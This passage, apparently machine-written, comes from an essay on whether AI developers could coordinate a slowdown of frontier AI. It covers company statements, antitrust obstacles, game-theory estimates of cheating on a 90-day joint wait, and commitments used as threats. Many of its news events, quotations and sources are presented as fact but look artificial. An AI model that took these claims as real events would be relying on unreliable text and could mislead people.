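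The letter's wording attracted support from people who disagree about the danger. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers "don't want a pause", only the option of slowing down. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter played down the risk of human extinction. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, which was easy for them because it called for action by the government rather than by them.

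OpenAI said in its statement that progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it. This is a loose condition, because OpenAI gave no figure or test for it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its own model training, so OpenAI will sometimes stop without waiting for rivals.

In September, Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). He accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). On November 30, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎*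 (2026). On November 22, Pachocki had suggested a common measure of AI capability based on perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. A shared measure could help developers agree on when a joint promise should take effect.

Google DeepMind's position is less clear. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that its head, Demis Hassabis, publicly agreed in September with Amodei's call to slow down. But agreeing with an essay is not a commitment that rivals can check. Parekh also lists the heads of SpaceX and Microsoft as supporters and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a dissenter.

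Parekh summarized the two governments' response that weekend as "Washington and Beijing pass". Basu sums up the terms of President Trump's accord with AI companies later that month partly as "press ahead", so the accord did little to reassure a company thinking of waiting. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each side learn of an accident, but it wouldn't limit what either side builds.

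Competition from China matters even to a deal between American companies. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of a lead that size. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips, which would help preserve the lead. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls the Institute's proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

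### Excuses and antitrust

A company can set a condition it expects nobody to meet and take credit for a promise it will never have to keep. The AI researcher Gary Marcus made this accusation about the Institute's statement, saying Anthropic wanted people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take" (Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*). David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, mocked the company for warning of disaster and racing ahead anyway.

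Anthropic's later six-week delay is some evidence against Marcus, because the company didn't wait for anyone else to act first. But it doesn't show that Anthropic would honour the much larger promise. The Institute's statement doesn't specify which rivals its condition covers, what evidence would satisfy it or who would judge. Specifying all three would answer Marcus better, because everyone could then see when Anthropic had to keep its promise.

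Antitrust law is a further obstacle. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and two developers that agreed to hold back their models for 90 days would come close to doing that. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust as one difficulty in coordinating a slowdown. Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty already discourages developers from working together on safety, and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly. Amodei wants a waiver from the US government, but Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one.

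Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable because a joint slowdown could protect the leading companies from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by imposing the same wait on every developer, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. Amodei has proposed such a rule for research, under which developers could not use new frontier models to help build more capable ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend the wait.

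### Who moves first?

If two developers each promise to wait once the other does, both can keep their word while neither waits. They could avoid this by signing a joint promise that takes effect for both at the same moment, but without one, one developer has to start waiting before the other does.

Going first is less risky when the promise is small. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', without asking rivals to do the same, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it. Amodei calls such imitation a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence. Letting in evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than holding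 back a model.

Steps also limit how much a developer can gain by cheating. Suppose the profits in the first table arrive evenly over the 90 days, and each developer starts racing as soon as it discovers that the other is racing. If discovery takes a week, a developer that cheats on the first day gains about $120 million that week and then loses about $920 million over the remaining 83 days. Cheating at the start would pay only if discovery took more than 36 days.

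Near the end of the wait, however, a developer that cheats has little future cooperation left to lose. If cheating still takes a week to discover, it becomes profitable in the last 17 days. Each developer can foresee this and may want to cheat before the other does. Expecting another joint wait for the next model would give both a reason to keep waiting, unless one of them expected the current model to decide the race.

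### Commitments that serve as threats

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make commitments can also be used to make threats. Even a promise to wait only if a rival waits contains a threat, because it implies that the developer will release an untested model if the rival doesn't wait. If the developer carried out that threat, the public would bear part of the harm.

A developer could also get ahead by committing to race. Suppose that in the first table, two untested releases at once would cause enough trouble to cost each developer another $5 billion. If both raced, each would then lose $3 billion, while a developer that waited as the other raced would break even. A developer that publicly and irreversibly committed to race could therefore force its rival to wait, and earn $4.5 billion. If both committed before learning of the other's decision, each would lose $3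 billion and neither could back down.

A bond that the developer forfeits if it fails to release the model by a certain date would work for this purpose, and chips with rules that their owner can't revoke might too. Whoever holds the bond or approves the rules would have to examine what the developer was committing to do, as well as whether the commitment was secure.
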